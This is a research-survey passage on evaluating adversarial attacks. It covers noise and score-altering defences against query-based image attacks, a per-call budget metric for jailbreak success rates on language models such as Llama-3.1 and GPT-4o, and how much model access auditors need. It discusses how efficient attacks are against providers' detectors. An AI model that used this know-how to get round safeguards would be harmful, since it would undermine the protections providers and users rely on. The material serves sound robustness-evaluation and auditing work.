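### Why hidden gradients aren't robustness

Some defences make the model's outputs less useful to an attacker searching for adversarial inputs. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add random noise to every query. Their analysis shows that the defence's effect depends on the size of this noise relative to the size of the attacker's changes.

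An attacker can estimate a gradient by adding and subtracting a random pattern of size σ and comparing the two scores. The scores typically differ by about 2σ|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. If the provider adds noise of size ν to each query, the difference shifts by about √2 · ν|g|. With ν ten times σ, the noise is about seven times as large as the signal, and the attacker has to average about 50 repeated measurements to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. An attacker who makes larger changes needs far fewer repeats.

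Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, mislead the attacker's search by altering the scores that the service returns. A CIFAR-10 classifier protected this way kept 80.59% accuracy against Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. They report that the method doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

This comparison can mislead readers about which model is more robust. If the service alters the scores but keeps the top label, the same perturbations still fool the model and are only harder to find by querying. An attacker who computes a perturbation on a surrogate model never uses the altered scores, so a model can resist a query attack very well and still fail against a transferred image. Adversarial training did worse in this test, but it changes which perturbations fool the model.

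Resistance to transferred attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to query attacks. On Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, the targeted transferred attack succeeded on 1.0% of images, but the targeted Boundary Attack succeeded on 95% when the attacker could send 200,000 queries and ignore the alarms.

Robustness tests should include gradient-based, query-based and transferred attacks, and count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. The result is still an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a better attack may exist.

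### Success within a fixed number of calls

An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose comparing attacks on language models at the same number of calls to the victim. For each request xᵢ, the attacker may make up to B calls and receives the answers yᵢ,₁ to yᵢ,B. A judge G gives each answer 1 if it meets the criterion of success and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate within B calls is

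ASR@B = (1/n) · Σᵢ max G(xᵢ, yᵢ,b), for b from 1 to B,

where n is the number of requests. The maximum means that one success among the B calls is enough.

He and colleagues chose calls to the victim model as their measure because every black-box attack has to make them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them. Outsiders generally can't find out how much computation a closed model uses per answer. Calls to the attacker's own models are counted separately, so an attack can't appear efficient by moving work to those models.

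The order of two attacks can reverse as B grows. He and colleagues tested both on 200 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model.

| | 5 calls | 100 calls | Average calls used, with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Second attack | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

Reporting only the result at 100 calls would favour the second attack, although the first is much more useful to someone who expects the provider to intervene early. The first attack leads by 34 requests at five calls, which is too many to be chance, while the second attack's lead of nine requests at 100 calls is less certain. Which attack does better also depends on the victim model. On GPT-4o, the first attack was still far ahead at 100 calls, with 85.0% against 54.5%.

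Success can rise with B, the number of calls allowed, even if the attacker learns nothing from the answers. If each call succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in B calls is 1 − (1 − p)^B. A method that works on 1% of calls would therefore have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 calls. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, up to 63% of requests could be counted as successes after 100 calls even if every attack failed. That share would be lower in practice because a judge's mistakes tend to cluster on particular requests, but a study with a large B still needs a very accurate judge.

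The same measure would make several comparisons between image and text attacks fairer. A transferred image that the attacker submits once belongs at B = 1. Zou and colleagues' highest rates belong at B = 4, because they counted a success if any of four suffixes worked. If the attacker builds a universal perturbation by querying the victim, the count should also include the T queries used to build it. Over N inputs, these add T/N calls per input, or about 49 for Willmott and colleagues' 40,000 queries and 810 photographs. Where flagged queries harm the attacker more than other queries, as on a social network, a study should count them separately.

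A provider can also use the curve to judge a detector. If the detector reliably stops an attacker after seven calls, the relevant success rate is the one within seven calls, not 100.

### How much access do auditors need?

An outside auditor with ordinary API access can run only the attacks that a customer could run. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have white-box access, which allows stronger attacks, closer study of the model's internal workings and tests that retrain it. They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

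Schaeffer and colleagues studied image jailbreaks that rarely transferred between models. If an auditor tried such images on a closed model and they failed, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model resisted image jailbreaks in general or whether these images had failed to transfer. Computing the gradient on the closed model itself would help settle the question.

Real attackers don't have the weights, so a test through the API gives a better picture of the present risk and is a reasonable choice for a provider deciding how to protect a service this month. But public surrogates improve and weights can leak, so a model that is safe only because attackers lack its gradient may not stay safe. White-box access isn't enough by itself either. If a classifier masks its gradients, an auditor who relies on projected gradient descent could miss many of the errors that Square Attack finds without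 the weights.

Wider access could also expose a provider's model weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could run gradient-based tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or work on the provider's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

Researchers outside the companies often have to work without such arrangements. Lu and colleagues and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested commercial models through interfaces open to any customer. Their success rates show what an attacker can already do, but not how much more an attacker could achieve with access to the model's gradients.
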